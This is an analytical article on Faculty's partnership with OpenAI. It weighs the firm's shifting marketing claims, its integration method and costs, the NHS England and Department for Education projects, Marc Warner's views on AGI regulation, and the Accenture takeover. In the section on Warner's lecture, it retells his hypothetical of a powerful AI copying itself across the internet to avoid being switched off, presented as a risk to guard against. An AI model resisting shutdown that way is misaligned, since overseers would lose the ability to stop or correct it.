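# Faculty's partnership with OpenAI: deploying GPT models in business and government

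## What Faculty and OpenAI announced

Faculty is a British company that builds artificial intelligence systems for businesses and public bodies. In March 2023 it announced that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had asked it to help organisations adopt OpenAI's models. Almost all public information about the deal comes from Faculty, which has since described it in different words to different buyers.

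Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded Faculty in London in 2014 as a fellowship programme that moved scientists with doctorates into data science jobs. It took its present name in 2019, and Warner was chief executive at the time of the OpenAI deal. Faculty is an applied AI firm that adapts existing techniques and models to a customer's problem. OpenAI, which launched in 2015, builds foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular uses, which Faculty does not build. OpenAI's products in early 2023 included ChatGPT and DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions.

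### Models, APIs and integration partners

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Most people use it through a web page. A company that wants the model in its own software uses an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An insurer's software might send a customer's letter to OpenAI's servers with an instruction to summarise it, and show the summary to a claims handler a moment later.

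Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for business customers* that OpenAI opened ChatGPT to businesses on 1 March 2023, and that Instacart and Shopify were among the first to announce features built on it. TechRadar's *Sorry, you won't even be able to escape ChatGPT at work now* gave the price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, a million words cost less than three dollars.

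The expensive part of deploying a model is the work around it: deciding which tasks suit it, connecting it to the customer's records, checking how often it produces false information, and getting staff to use it. An integration partner is a firm that does this work, connecting another company's technology to a customer's data, software and working practices.

Faculty also does red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that its developer can fix the faults. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, describes it as a structured exercise in thinking like an opponent. Developers often bring in outside testers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists the steps in such a campaign: setting the scope, choosing the testers, deciding which models they can use and specifying the format of their reports.

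Governments test models too. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does this. It began in 2023 as a taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Meyer (2025) writes in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that its original job was to tackle security risks such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Faculty has held paid government contracts for this kind of testing alongside its work with OpenAI.

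### The announcement of 13 March 2023

In its announcement, Faculty (2023) called itself OpenAI's "first technical system integrations partner and only European partner". Its role would be to "evaluate, optimise and integrate OpenAI's products". A later sales page, Faculty's *Open AI's First Integration Partner for the UK & EU*, explains these three tasks. Evaluating means working out whether, how and when a customer should use the technology, testing it safely and ranking the possible uses. Optimising covers training, deployment and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples from the customer's own field. Integrating means connecting OpenAI's products to the customer's existing systems.

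Faculty did not need OpenAI's approval for any of this. Any business could buy API access by then, and Faculty said it was already using OpenAI's tools for four named customers, including NHS England. The partnership therefore gave a name to work that was already under way. It presumably also brought something new, such as introductions to customers or technical help from OpenAI's engineers, but Faculty did not say what.

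Speaking for OpenAI, Zack Kass said the company had chosen Faculty because Faculty understood the technology and its potential, and had the experience to see it "implemented successfully and safely". Warner presented safety as a commercial matter as well as a moral one. He said the benefits to productivity and wellbeing were vast and "the risks are real", so a responsible rollout was needed to capture the benefits and build trust.

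Kass spoke for the commercial side of OpenAI. Faculty gave his title as Chief Customer Officer, while Information Age's *OpenAI and Faculty partner to open generative AI use cases* called him head of GTM ("go-to-market", roughly sales and distribution). The wording of his endorsement also varied. The March text quoted his prediction that generative AI would "reshape the world in ways we can't yet imagine", but in a client briefing the following month, Faculty (2023) quoted him as saying it would "change the world". The difference is minor, but these are marketing quotations and therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI had examined or agreed to.

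Three weeks earlier, he had praised another firm, the American management consultancy Bain & Company. On 21 February, Bain & Company (2023) announced a global services alliance with OpenAI to help clients use ChatGPT and other tools, starting with Coca-Cola. Bain promised to embed AI in its clients' operations, which sounds much like integration, so Faculty's claim to be "first" depends heavily on the words "technical system integrations". The distinction is defensible because Bain is known for strategy advice and Faculty for writing software, though Bain also advertised more than 500 data scientists, engineers and other specialists. Faculty's claim to be the "only European partner" makes sense if it means the only partner based in Europe, but much less if it means the only one working there, since Bain's alliance was global.

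Faculty's release emphasises safety throughout, whereas Bain's uses the word "safe" only in a standard description of OpenAI's mission. Kass talked to Bain's audience about value and "massive business transformation". Safety distinguished Faculty's offer from that of Bain, a much larger consultancy that was not yet selling it.

### What Faculty left out

In the software industry, a "partnership" can mean a revenue-sharing contract or little more than permission to use a logo. The March announcement does not include enough detail to tell which this was. It gives no sum of money or end date. OpenAI may have paid Faculty, Faculty may have paid OpenAI, or each may have billed the customer for its own part.

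Faculty claimed to be OpenAI's only European partner but did not claim that OpenAI had promised to take on no others. Later in the same text, Faculty is described as OpenAI's "first European partner", which leaves open the possibility of more partners later.

The announcement also omits any referral terms. OpenAI "asked" Faculty to help its clients, which suggests that OpenAI meant to send customers to Faculty, but we don't know how many, or whether anyone earned a commission. This affects how far a customer should trust Faculty's advice, because a firm that earns a fee on every OpenAI sale has much more reason to recommend OpenAI over a competitor than a firm that bills only for its own time.

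Faculty also did not say whether it would see new models before the public did. The question was immediately relevant because OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day.

OpenAI could have filled some of these gaps, but it appears to have published no announcement of its own. Its only contribution seems to be Kass's quotation in Faculty's text. Information Age repeated the main claims and added no terms. Most likely, OpenAI let its partners make the announcements, as Bain also announced its own partnership. The description of Faculty's status therefore rests on Faculty's word and an approving quotation that does not contain "first" or "only".

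### From "only partner" to "safety partner"

Faculty's description of the partnership changed within three months. In March, it had claimed "first" for technical integration and "only" for Europe. In June 2023, the BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* reported that Faculty said it was OpenAI's "only technical partner" helping customers to put ChatGPT and other products safely into their systems. This version used "only" for the technical partnership and dropped Europe. *Faculty Science Ltd*, an undated company profile on the website of the trade body ADS Group, also calls Faculty "OpenAI's only Technical Partner". The claim may have been true for a while, but neither page cites OpenAI for it.

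By May 2024 Faculty was making the claim in the past tense. "We were OpenAI's first technology partner", it wrote in its *G-Cloud 14 Applied AI Services Service Definition*, a brochure for G-Cloud, the UK government's catalogue through which public bodies buy cloud software and related services. The past tense is more careful, but "technology partner" is a broader term than the original phrase, which was clumsy but easier to defend. If "technology partner" has its ordinary meaning, Faculty was not the first, because Microsoft already had a partnership with OpenAI, which Information Age described in March 2023 as recently extended.

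These wordings make different claims. If Faculty was OpenAI's first partner in March 2023, that remains true however many partners OpenAI signs afterwards, whereas "only" stops being true when the next one signs. An exclusive right would be a binding promise by OpenAI to keep others out, and no public document shows that Faculty ever had one. Buyers could easily miss the distinction. In its G-Cloud entry, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model (LLM) End-to-End Product Development*, Faculty tells government departments that as OpenAI's first technology implementation partner it is "uniquely able" to help them. Having been first might mean more practice, but it does not make a firm unique a year later unless the contract came with some privilege that Faculty has not disclosed.

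Whatever arrangement Faculty had with OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI has since worked with many other firms. In May 2024 PwC, the accounting and consulting group, became the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* (Haranas, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a new OpenAI Partner Network whose members included PwC, Bain, Boston Consulting Group and Accenture. These facts are consistent with a short or narrow exclusivity in 2023, such as one covering European integration firms for a few months, but not with a broad and lasting one.

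Faculty was not exclusive to OpenAI either. In the same G-Cloud entry, it offers to benchmark ChatGPT and GPT-4 against other models, including Google's BERT and "LAMA" (presumably Meta's Llama), and to use both open-source and proprietary tools.

Meanwhile, the relationship was changing. The May 2024 brochure already included both the "first technology partner" line and a newer claim that the most prominent AI laboratories used Faculty to red team their foundation models. By January 2026, Faculty's *G-Cloud 15 Applied AI Lot 2b* (2026) had dropped the integration claim and described the company as "safety partner to frontier labs like OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic is the American developer of the Claude models and a direct competitor of OpenAI. The document also replaced Kass's endorsement with one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who thanked Faculty for its "efforts contributing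 to red teaming". Faculty itself published both endorsements.

Red teaming for OpenAI is a different business from the integration partnership Faculty announced in 2023. An integration partner works for OpenAI's customers, whereas a red teamer works for OpenAI, and The Stack listed OpenAI among Faculty's clients when Accenture agreed to buy the firm in January 2026. Faculty's red-teaming role has since grown. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Faculty would lead a programme placing evaluators inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Their work includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards. They are also to observe models during training, which gives them access to unreleased models. The 2023 announcement did not mention such access, and Anthropic's arrangement does not show what OpenAI allowed Faculty to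 see that year.

### Whether Faculty resold the models

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty resold AI models, including OpenAI's. Faculty lists its supplier type as "Not a reseller" in its G-Cloud 14 entry.

A reseller sells customers access to the model, pays OpenAI for it, and normally keeps a margin or a commission. PwC became a reseller under an agreement of May 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *PwC First to Resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise to Clients* (2024) describes the firm as selling OpenAI products directly to its clients. An integrator charges for labour. Its customer can pay OpenAI or a cloud provider directly for tokens, and pay the integrator separately for the days that engineers spent building the system.

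A firm can have a services alliance with OpenAI without selling its tools, and vice versa. Bain had a services alliance from February 2023 and expanded the partnership to sell OpenAI's tools only in October 2024, according to CDO Magazine's *Bain & Co. Expands Partnership with OpenAI* (2024). So being an OpenAI partner in 2023 did not make Faculty a reseller.

The G-Cloud prices suggest that Faculty charges for labour. Faculty quotes £700 to £3,000 "a unit a day", which looks like day rates for staff, and the entry lists no separate charge for model use. However, Faculty supplied this information itself, and it covers one service in one government catalogue, not what Faculty sold to private companies. Faculty also says in the entry that it can work inside a client's private cloud or run a system outside the client's infrastructure. If it runs the system outside, Faculty might well hold the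 OpenAI account itself and include the cost of the tokens in its bill. That might be treated in accounting as passing on an expense, but it could also fairly be called reselling.

Paw and Atkinson (2024) say in *PwC is accelerating adoption of AI with ChatGPT Enterprise* that PwC is OpenAI's first reseller for that product. If that is right, Faculty was not reselling ChatGPT Enterprise before May 2024, though it may still have been reselling the API models on which it built its systems. Faculty's March 2023 promise to let customers "access, customise and apply" the technology is ambiguous, because "access" could mean selling it to them or showing them how to sign up.

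The Guardian may have known of particular sales, or it may have used "reselling" loosely to describe a business built on other companies' models. A contract or invoice showing who paid OpenAI for the tokens would settle the question, but Faculty has published neither.

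## How Faculty put OpenAI's models to work

In April 2023, a month after the announcement, Warner and three colleagues briefed executives on how to use OpenAI's models. Their slides, *Making better decisions with Generative AI* (2023), contain the fullest public description of Faculty's method. The slides are sales material, so they describe what Faculty proposed, which may differ from what its engineers did for any one client. Later documents from NHS England and the Department for Education describe actual projects more directly.

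### Choosing a task

Faculty sorted possible tasks on a grid by how far they depend on language, as opposed to structured data such as sales figures, and by how much damage a single error does. LLMs suit tasks that are mostly language and can tolerate small errors, such as summarising phone calls. Where the work is mostly language but one mistake can be serious, as in legal advice, Faculty would leave the decision to experts and use an LLM at most to help them. Tasks based on structured data go to older methods: interpretable statistics and machine learning where errors are serious, and standard AI models where they aren't, perhaps with an LLM to help explain the results.

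This is a sensible filter, and it excludes much of what an executive might have wanted from ChatGPT in 2023. Sales forecasting, for example, calls for a model trained on sales data.

Faculty then described four ways of using a model, each of which generally requires more technical change than the one before:

- **Interactive:** staff type requests into a chat page.
- **Integrated:** the company uses AI features that its software suppliers have added to existing tools.
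- **Customised:** engineers refine a model for the company's own tasks and data.
- **Fully integrated:** engineers connect the model to a larger decision process and to the company's other machine-learning models.

A company could manage the first two largely without Faculty, whose skills mattered more for the last two.

The advice came in three stages over about a month. One or two half-day workshops produced a list of possible uses. Over the next two to three weeks, Faculty assessed each use for feasibility, benefit, cost and safety, and decided which of the four approaches suited it. In the final week, Faculty produced a technical design and a build plan and handed them over to the customer. Building the system was a further job, and the slides give no duration or price for it.

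### The layer around the model

Faculty designed a layer of software and human checks, which it called the "LLM layer", to sit between the customer's data and OpenAI. Before a request goes out, the software prepares the data and puts it into a prompt that engineers have tested. The software can then check or reformat the reply, and people review the results. The layer also covers fine-tuning, keeping costs down, and ongoing adjustments as engineers learn from mistakes.

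One example in the briefing is a company whose staff deal with customers by phone. Software transcribes a call and passes the transcript to an LLM, which scores the call, assesses the language and the operator's empathy, and raises red flags. A supervisor reviews the red flags, the operator reads the feedback, and their responses go back into the system. At longer intervals, an LLM summarises a batch of transcripts along with paperwork from completed jobs, and a manager uses the summary to set actions for the next period.

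The supervisor is there to catch the model's mistakes but reviews only the calls the model flags. The supervisor can therefore dismiss a warning about a polite call, but if the model misses an abusive one, perhaps only the operator will know. Supervisors could also check a random sample of unflagged calls, but Faculty's diagram does not include that step.

The example also shows a problem with the grid, because how serious an error is depends on whom it affects. One wrong score hardly matters to a company that handles thousands of calls, but it may matter a lot to the operator whose appraisal it lowers.

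### What a call cost

In the briefing, Faculty estimated that a half-hour discussion comes to between 6,500 and 9,500 tokens. A call of 8,000 tokens, the middle of that range, is about 6,000 words long. At the briefing's prices, processing it once would have cost between two cents and a dollar:

| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens, April 2023 | Cost of an 8,000-token call |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $0.002 | $0.016 |
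| GPT-3.5 (Da Vinci) | $0.02 | $0.16 |
| GPT-4 | $0.12 | $0.96 |

These are 2023 prices for models OpenAI has since replaced, so they don't show what a client would pay today. But the gap between them was large. A call centre handling 1,000 such calls a day would have paid $16 a day with ChatGPT and $960, or 60 times as much, with GPT-4, which is why Faculty told clients they would not always need the best model.

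The GPT-4 figure is probably too high for this job. The briefing gives only one price for each model, but OpenAI charges less for the text a customer sends than for the text the model generates, and nearly all the text in this job is the transcript the customer sends.

### What the safety checks could catch

Faculty's safety checklist has four headings. Robustness covers whether the system copes with new cases and deliberate attacks, and whether the surrounding process limits the effect of errors. Fairness covers bias and statistical validation. Privacy covers unnecessary exposure of data and whether someone could extract sensitive information from the model. Explainability covers whether people can understand and monitor the system, and who is accountable for it. The slide lists questions but no tests or pass marks.

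Engineers can answer many of these questions by testing the whole system. In the call example, they could run it on transcripts that supervisors had already scored and count the disagreements. They could compare its scores for different groups of staff, remove customers' names before the text leaves the company, and try to trick the system with hostile input.

Other faults are inside the model, which OpenAI trained and Faculty could only adjust. An LLM can invent facts, reproduce biases from its training text, and lack information about events after its training. Fine-tuning may make some of these faults rarer and the layer may catch some bad answers, but a fault can still appear on an input that nobody tested. In the briefing, Faculty advertised GPT-4 as 40% more likely than GPT-3 to give a factually correct answer, but a customer would also need to know how often it was still wrong.

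Explainability is the weakest part of the scheme. Faculty told executives that older AI models' outputs can be hard to explain, whereas generative models produce text that people easily understand. But a readable answer does not explain how the model arrived at it. An LLM that gives a call a low score for empathy can also give a reason, and that reason may have little to do with how it calculated the score.

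On its later sales page, Faculty invited customers to "avoid hallucination, biased results, misinformation and data privacy breaches" with Frontier, its decision-support software. Nothing in the checklist justifies the claim that customers would avoid these problems, though Faculty could fairly have said that they would reduce them.

### The first four customers

The four customers Faculty named in March 2023 were at different stages. Pharmanovia, a pharmaceutical company, wanted to help doctors and its own teams understand complex medical information quickly, and Faculty was helping it evaluate OpenAI's models. WebMD, the American health information publisher, was evaluating and optimising the technology to summarise medical information for its editors. Neither company described a live product. Errors in medical information can be harmful, though WebMD's editors could catch faulty summaries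 before they reached the public.

The other two were further along. NHS England had already used an OpenAI model to create synthetic doctors' notes, and Elastik, an education software company, said Faculty was integrating OpenAI's models into its real-time writing tools. Faculty said Elastik's marking saved "hours of teacher time", but the announcement gives no measured results for any of the four.

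NHS England's *Building a Tool to Assess the Privacy Risk of Text Data* almost certainly describes the same project. It attributes the work to an "external commission" and does not name Faculty, but the purpose, the synthetic notes and the use of an OpenAI model all match. The project aimed to measure how easily someone could identify a patient from free-text medical notes, which can reveal who a patient is even without a name.

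The tool used a program called Synthea to generate structured records for fictional patients, and GPT-3.5 to turn those records into readable notes. Other software picked out the identifying details in each note, and an algorithm estimated the risk that those details would single out one person. A further analysis showed which details added most to the risk. NHS England could run the process before and after anonymising a set of notes to see how much the anonymisation had reduced the risk.

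This was a good use of an LLM under Faculty's own criteria. GPT-3.5 had to write plausible text about fictional people, so a mistake could not directly harm a patient.

The team delivered working code in ten weeks but tested only the first of three levels of identifiers, and key parts depended on commercial products. In *Advancing Privacy Fingerprint (PrivFp) using modern generative methods*, a call for doctoral interns, NHS England described another limitation: the project had "fixed early on" which technologies it would use.

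NHS England's extended version of *Building a Tool to Assess the Privacy Risk of Text Data* describes a follow-up project that replaced GPT-3.5 with Meta's Llama 2, which NHS England could run locally, and replaced Amazon's software for finding identifying details with an open-source model. If the match is right, NHS England kept Faculty's idea but no longer used OpenAI's model for it. The new version was still a proof of concept, suitable only for demonstrations.

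NHS England's *Synthetic clinical notes* (2026) presents a newer system that its developers still tested with OpenAI's GPT-4o but designed to work with any LLM. Nothing connects Faculty to that system.

Faculty's undated case study on Elastik, *Freeing up teachers' time with automated essay grading*, reports that more than 600 schools in the UK and Australia use the grading tool, that it can evaluate 1,000 essays in under ten minutes, and that it saves up to 15 hours of grading a week. Faculty trained an LLM on more than 3,000 essays that teachers had marked. A separate AI model produced an overall mark and marks for individual sections, which teachers could change.

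These figures don't show whether the marks were right. Faculty does not report how often the tool's marks agreed with teachers' marks or how it measured the time saved, and "up to" 15 hours could be the saving for a single unusually busy teacher. The case study also doesn't name an OpenAI model, so the 2023 announcement is the basis for linking this work to the partnership. Elastik was considering extending the tool to high-stakes exams, where accuracy would matter more and the task would move towards the expert-led corner of Faculty's grid.

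### A marking prototype with published results

Faculty built another marking tool for the Department for Education between September 2023 and March 2024, this time using OpenAI's models and publishing error rates. The department's *Use Cases for Generative AI in Education* (2024) gives the details. Faculty tested its own tool and appears to have written much of the report, but some of the results are unfavourable.

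The prototype took typed English work by Year 4 pupils, aged eight or nine. It found errors in spelling, punctuation and grammar and matched them to requirements in the National Curriculum. It then produced feedback for the teacher, feedback for the pupil and four worksheets.

LanguageTool, an open-source, rule-based proofreading program, first caught simple misspellings. GPT-4 then searched for mistakes that depend on context, such as "Their going to the park". GPT-4 Turbo wrote the feedback and worksheets. Faculty also added checks for unsuitable content and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to change the model's behaviour).

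The prototype shows why preparing a model's inputs can matter. When Faculty supplied the full curriculum text, GPT often failed to match an error to any requirement, and the matches it did produce were almost always wrong or inconsistent. Faculty instead rewrote selected requirements as a structured list with definitions and examples, an approach that cost about a seventh as much.

The finished tool cost about 37p per essay in model charges, or £11.20 for a class of 30. Finding the errors cost 6p of that, and the rest went on feedback and worksheets.

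Faculty's headline accuracy figure of 92% comes from a test on 47 sentences with one error each. When LanguageTool searched for errors and GPT only helped classify them, the tool correctly located and classified 12. Having GPT search for errors too raised the number to 30, and further engineering raised it to 43. But GPT had written the test sentences, and Faculty kept adjusting the tool based on its results on them, so the score probably overstates the tool's accuracy.

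For a harder test, Faculty corrected eleven pupils' essays and inserted known errors. The tool missed 41% of those errors, which is a serious failure for a marking tool. Faculty also reports a "misdetection or false discovery rate" of 46%, which presumably means that nearly half of the tool's flags were wrong in some way. Faculty describes performance on the longer tests as "slightly degraded" in the main text and gives these figures only in an appendix.

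Even the report's sample output contains a false alarm. One pupil wrote "i lay under the cover, staring at the ceiling", and GPT wrongly inserted a comma after "staring".

Teachers liked the prototype more than these figures might suggest. Six teachers each rated the output for three essays, giving 18 ratings for each type of material. The teacher feedback scored four or five out of five in 13 cases, the worksheets in 14 and the pupil feedback in 10. Teachers may have found clear, encouraging feedback useful even when it missed errors, but such feedback can also make those errors harder to notice.

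Teachers in a separate test expected the tool to save time, but Faculty did not measure whether it did. Children of that age usually write by hand, and the prototype could not read handwriting, so a teacher would first have to type out each essay.

One of Faculty's experiments provides evidence about what an integration partner adds. Faculty cut its feedback prompt down to the essay and a very short description of the task, then restored the other instructions and error data step by step. The average quality score rose only from 65.6 to 66.6 out of 100, which is within the normal variation. GPT supplied most of the component scores, so a teacher might have noticed differences that the scoring missed. However, the scores fell when Faculty deliberately made a piece of feedback worse, so the scoring could detect at least some differences in quality.

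If the result is right, a teacher could get feedback of similar quality by giving the same model a short prompt. Faculty's engineering helped much more with finding and classifying errors, and it made the format of the feedback more consistent.

UKAuthority's *DfE research highlights potential for GenAI in education* reported that ministers announced £4 million for AI education tools, including a data store for developers, on the day the research came out. Faculty later won a £3 million contract for the store, according to Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'*. The store was to hold curriculum material and, only with parents' consent, anonymised pupil work.

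### What public bodies could buy

Other public bodies could hire Faculty through G-Cloud. Faculty's generative AI service there includes finding suitable uses, fine-tuning models, writing prompts and building products, much the same work as the 2023 briefing described. In the G-Cloud 14 entry, Faculty offers no free trial and no discount for educational organisations.

If the listed price of £700 to £3,000 a unit a day is for one person, the three to four weeks of scoping and planning in the briefing would cost between £10,500 and £60,000 for each person working full time. For a small project, model charges are minor by comparison, since £10,500 would cover about 28,000 essays in the Department for Education's prototype.

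According to the entry, Faculty typically works inside a client's own infrastructure, "so the data doesn't leave their secure network". That cannot be wholly true of a system that uses OpenAI's API, because the text of every prompt has to reach OpenAI's servers. A department would need to know exactly what the prompts contained. Faculty recognised the problem in its education work, where it listed pupils' privacy when using the OpenAI API among the issues any future product would have to address.

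## How the partnership fitted Marc Warner's strategy

In June 2023, three months after Faculty announced its work with OpenAI, Warner told the BBC that some of the most powerful AI systems might eventually have to be banned. OpenAI is trying to build such systems. Whether Warner could consistently hold this view while selling OpenAI's models depends on a distinction he drew between two kinds of AI.

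### Narrow AI, AGI and the two zones

Warner thought governments could regulate narrow AI, which does a specific task such as translating text or looking for cancers in medical images, as they regulate existing technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at essentially every task. He wanted transparency and audit requirements for AGI, more built-in safety technology and, "at the very least", strong limits on computing power. He saw a strong argument for eventually banning algorithms above a certain complexity or amount of computing power, but he gave no figure and said the decision belonged to governments. He said nobody could give a good scientific reason why machines smarter than people should be safe. He had also signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

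He explained his reasoning at more length that November in *Human Led Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, 2023), a free public lecture at Gresham College in London. He imagined asking a robot to fetch a coffee as quickly as possible. The robot smashes the office door on the way out. He forbids that, and the next day it steps on the cat. He keeps adding rules until the robot notices rain and comes back without coffee. People leave most of what they want unsaid, and nobody knows how to write all of it into a machine's goal. A much more powerful system with a badly written goal might copy itself across the internet, because being switched off would stop it from finishing the job.

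Warner placed systems on a chart of capability against generality. A chess computer is capable but narrow, and ChatGPT is much more general, though less so than a person. The "green zone" contains AI that people have used for decades in circumstances they completely understand and control. In the "red zone", people lack that understanding and control. Warner wanted Britain to move as fast as reasonably possible in the green zone and to be cautious in the red. One reason he gave for speed was that Britain's economy had barely grown since 2008.

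Warner was less definite about regulation than he had been in June. He warned that Britain had regulated even housing and energy badly, and that poor rules for AI could make matters worse. He said he did not know whether the pessimists or the optimists about AI were right. Pessimists expect superintelligence soon and think it will be hard to control, so they want to stop most research and move the rest into one international centre. Optimists want wide deployment.

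He said the industry's current approach was mostly producing "powerful but uncontrolled and poorly understood algorithms", on "some kind of cusp" between the zones. He preferred that developers either build general systems gradually from parts they understood or aim for the red zone with mathematical guarantees of safety.

Faculty's own approach, which he called human-led AI, has three tenets:

- **Safe:** a governance mechanism controls what every algorithm does.
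- **Modular:** engineers can test and understand each component separately.
- **Human-centric:** explainability is part of the structure and the algorithms.

### Whether a GPT system can be human-led

Software around GPT can satisfy much of the first tenet by limiting what the model's output can do. If the software only lets the model put text into a form, a bad answer cannot send a payment or delete a record. But what the model writes depends mainly on OpenAI's training.

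A system can also be modular. In the Department for Education's marking prototype, Faculty could change which program searched for errors and measure the difference. But an integrator cannot take GPT itself apart in the same way. Its engineers can test GPT's answers, but Warner's tenet also requires them to understand the model.

GPT is weakest on explainability, because the explanation it generates for an answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. The surrounding software can at least record which documents and instructions went into the answer, so that a person can check them.

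Warner's examples of human-led AI were managing patient flow in NHS hospitals, running supply chains and keeping machines working. These look like the structured-data problems for which Faculty's April 2023 briefing recommended older methods. GPT fits the tenets of human-led AI much less well.

One reasonable defence of the partnership is that a poorly understood component can still do a well-understood job, such as writing NHS England's synthetic notes. Warner described the green zone partly in terms of the circumstances in which people use AI, and on that reading a carefully limited GPT system could belong there. But his remark about the cusp was about the algorithms that companies were creating, which a customer can't change by using them carefully. Warner never settled whether the zones classify uses, in which case the partnership fits his views, or models, in which case it fits badly.

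His commercial argument has a similar gap. "To get value out of the technology, you need the safety", he told the BBC, just as an aeroplane needs working engines. This is largely true when the harm would fall on Faculty's customers. A bank will get little from a tool if it cannot trust the tool's summaries of loan applications, and it may well pay someone to catch the mistakes. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on other people. A model could serve the bank perfectly and also help a stranger make a weapon, and the bank would have little commercial reason to pay to prevent that. Warner's call for government limits on AGI suggests that he did not expect customers to solve this problem.

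### Whether the sales helped fund AGI

The other difficulty is that a firm that brings OpenAI paying customers helps fund the research that Warner thought might need limits. This objection is an inference, and no named critic appears to have made it against Faculty, but the facts behind it are solid. TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put business customers at roughly 40% of revenue in January 2026 and expected nearly 50% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its spending on deployment as a way to accelerate its AGI mission.

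Warner said in the lecture that the pursuit of wealth, fame and power gives companies and individuals an incentive to race. A commercial partner of OpenAI adds to that incentive, even if it also makes each deployment safer. Faculty's contribution was probably tiny, because companies could buy OpenAI's models without its help, and many of its clients would presumably have done so.

The rules he proposed would also have been much less of a burden on Faculty than on OpenAI. Faculty does not train foundation models, so a cap on computing power would not have directly affected its main business, and audit requirements would probably have created work for firms that test models. But he was asking for limits on a company whose products he sold, so this doesn't make him insincere.

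### A business built on other companies' models

Faculty supplied engineers, controls and its own software, while OpenAI and its investors paid to train the models. In the year to March 2025, Faculty's revenue rose 29% to £41.7 million and it lost £3.8 million before tax, according to *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026), an article on the trade site Consultancy.uk. With about 400 staff, Faculty made a little over £100,000 in revenue per employee, and a firm that mostly sells its employees' time has to keep hiring to grow.

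Software can grow faster because each new customer does not need another team of the same size. Faculty's product was Faculty Frontier, decision-support software that combines a company's data, and Faculty promoted it on its OpenAI page. Under the heading "Better together: OpenAI + Frontier", Faculty promised that Frontier would provide "governance and control". ChatGPT's fame attracted customers, but Frontier was the product Faculty owned. Faculty did not explain on the page how the two products worked together.

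Faculty also widened its choice of suppliers. It tested models for Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and by early 2025 it had a partnership with the French LLM developer Mistral. Coulter (2025) reports in *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* that Faculty and Mistral planned to help each other meet potential clients in their home markets.

Mistral was especially useful to Faculty's defence unit, which had grown from nothing to around 70 people in four years. Its head, Andrew van der Lem, said Britain and Europe needed sovereignty in defence and a protected supply chain. Mistral sells models that customers can run on their own computers, so a defence ministry need not send its prompts to an American company. Running the model locally also lets engineers keep testing the same version, but it does not make the model easier to understand. This matters when the stakes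 are high, as with van der Lem's suggestion of asking an LLM what would happen if soldiers blockaded a bridge.

### The sale to Accenture

Accenture, the consulting company, announced on 6 January 2026 that it would buy Faculty. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Warner would become Accenture's chief technology officer and that Accenture would also offer the Frontier product. UKTN's *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition* reported that the purchase closed on 16 March and that more than 400 staff moved to Accenture.

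The companies did not disclose the price. Consultancy.uk cites a Financial Times report in which Apax Digital and Mercuri, which had both invested in Faculty, put its value in the sale at more than $1 billion (£740 million). Investors have an interest in publicising a high valuation. If their figure is right, the deal valued Faculty at nearly 18 times its annual revenue, or about £1.8 million per employee. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* concluded that the takeover seemed to be more about people than products.

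Accenture probably did not buy Faculty for its link to OpenAI, because Accenture already had one. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that Accenture would give ChatGPT Enterprise to tens of thousands of its staff and treat OpenAI as one of its primary AI partners. OpenAI would supply implementation playbooks and security guidance. Days later, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. Accenture, like Faculty, was working with several model developers.

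Warner remains Faculty's chief executive alongside his new job. *Marc Warner*, his profile at Accenture, credits Faculty with helping OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories ensure that their newest models are "safe, human-led and explainable". This claim goes much further than his lecture did. In 2023, human-led AI was Faculty's alternative to poorly understood models. Testing can find faults in such a model, but it cannot make the model explainable or ensure that it is safe.

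Warner's recent remarks have mostly been about adoption. At an Accenture-sponsored event in October 2026, he said the number of processes in large organisations that had been "really, truly reinvented with AI" at their core was "basically close to zero". Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Close to zero'*, reports that Warner compared most companies to early factories that used electricity only for lighting, because these companies had put AI into marketing and meeting notes but left their main processes alone. He called AI transformations "politics projects" and said that until recently he had thought of them as technology projects.

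This is a striking admission from someone who had sold AI systems for a decade, but it is also a good sales pitch, since Accenture earns money by reorganising companies. Following it would also lead clients into riskier work. Warner acknowledged that core processes are risky, yet he told companies not to worry much about blame when projects fail, except after critical incidents such as a major security breach. In 2023 he praised the aerospace industry for investigating crashes to learn from them. The two views are compatible if companies investigate their smaller failures just as carefully.

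He also said that, by Accenture's calculations, AI progress would not slow until close to 2030. By his 2023 argument, that should make limits on AGI more urgent, but Lichtenberg does not report him saying anything about such limits. One business panel is too little evidence to conclude that he has changed his mind.

### OpenAI's later routes to customers

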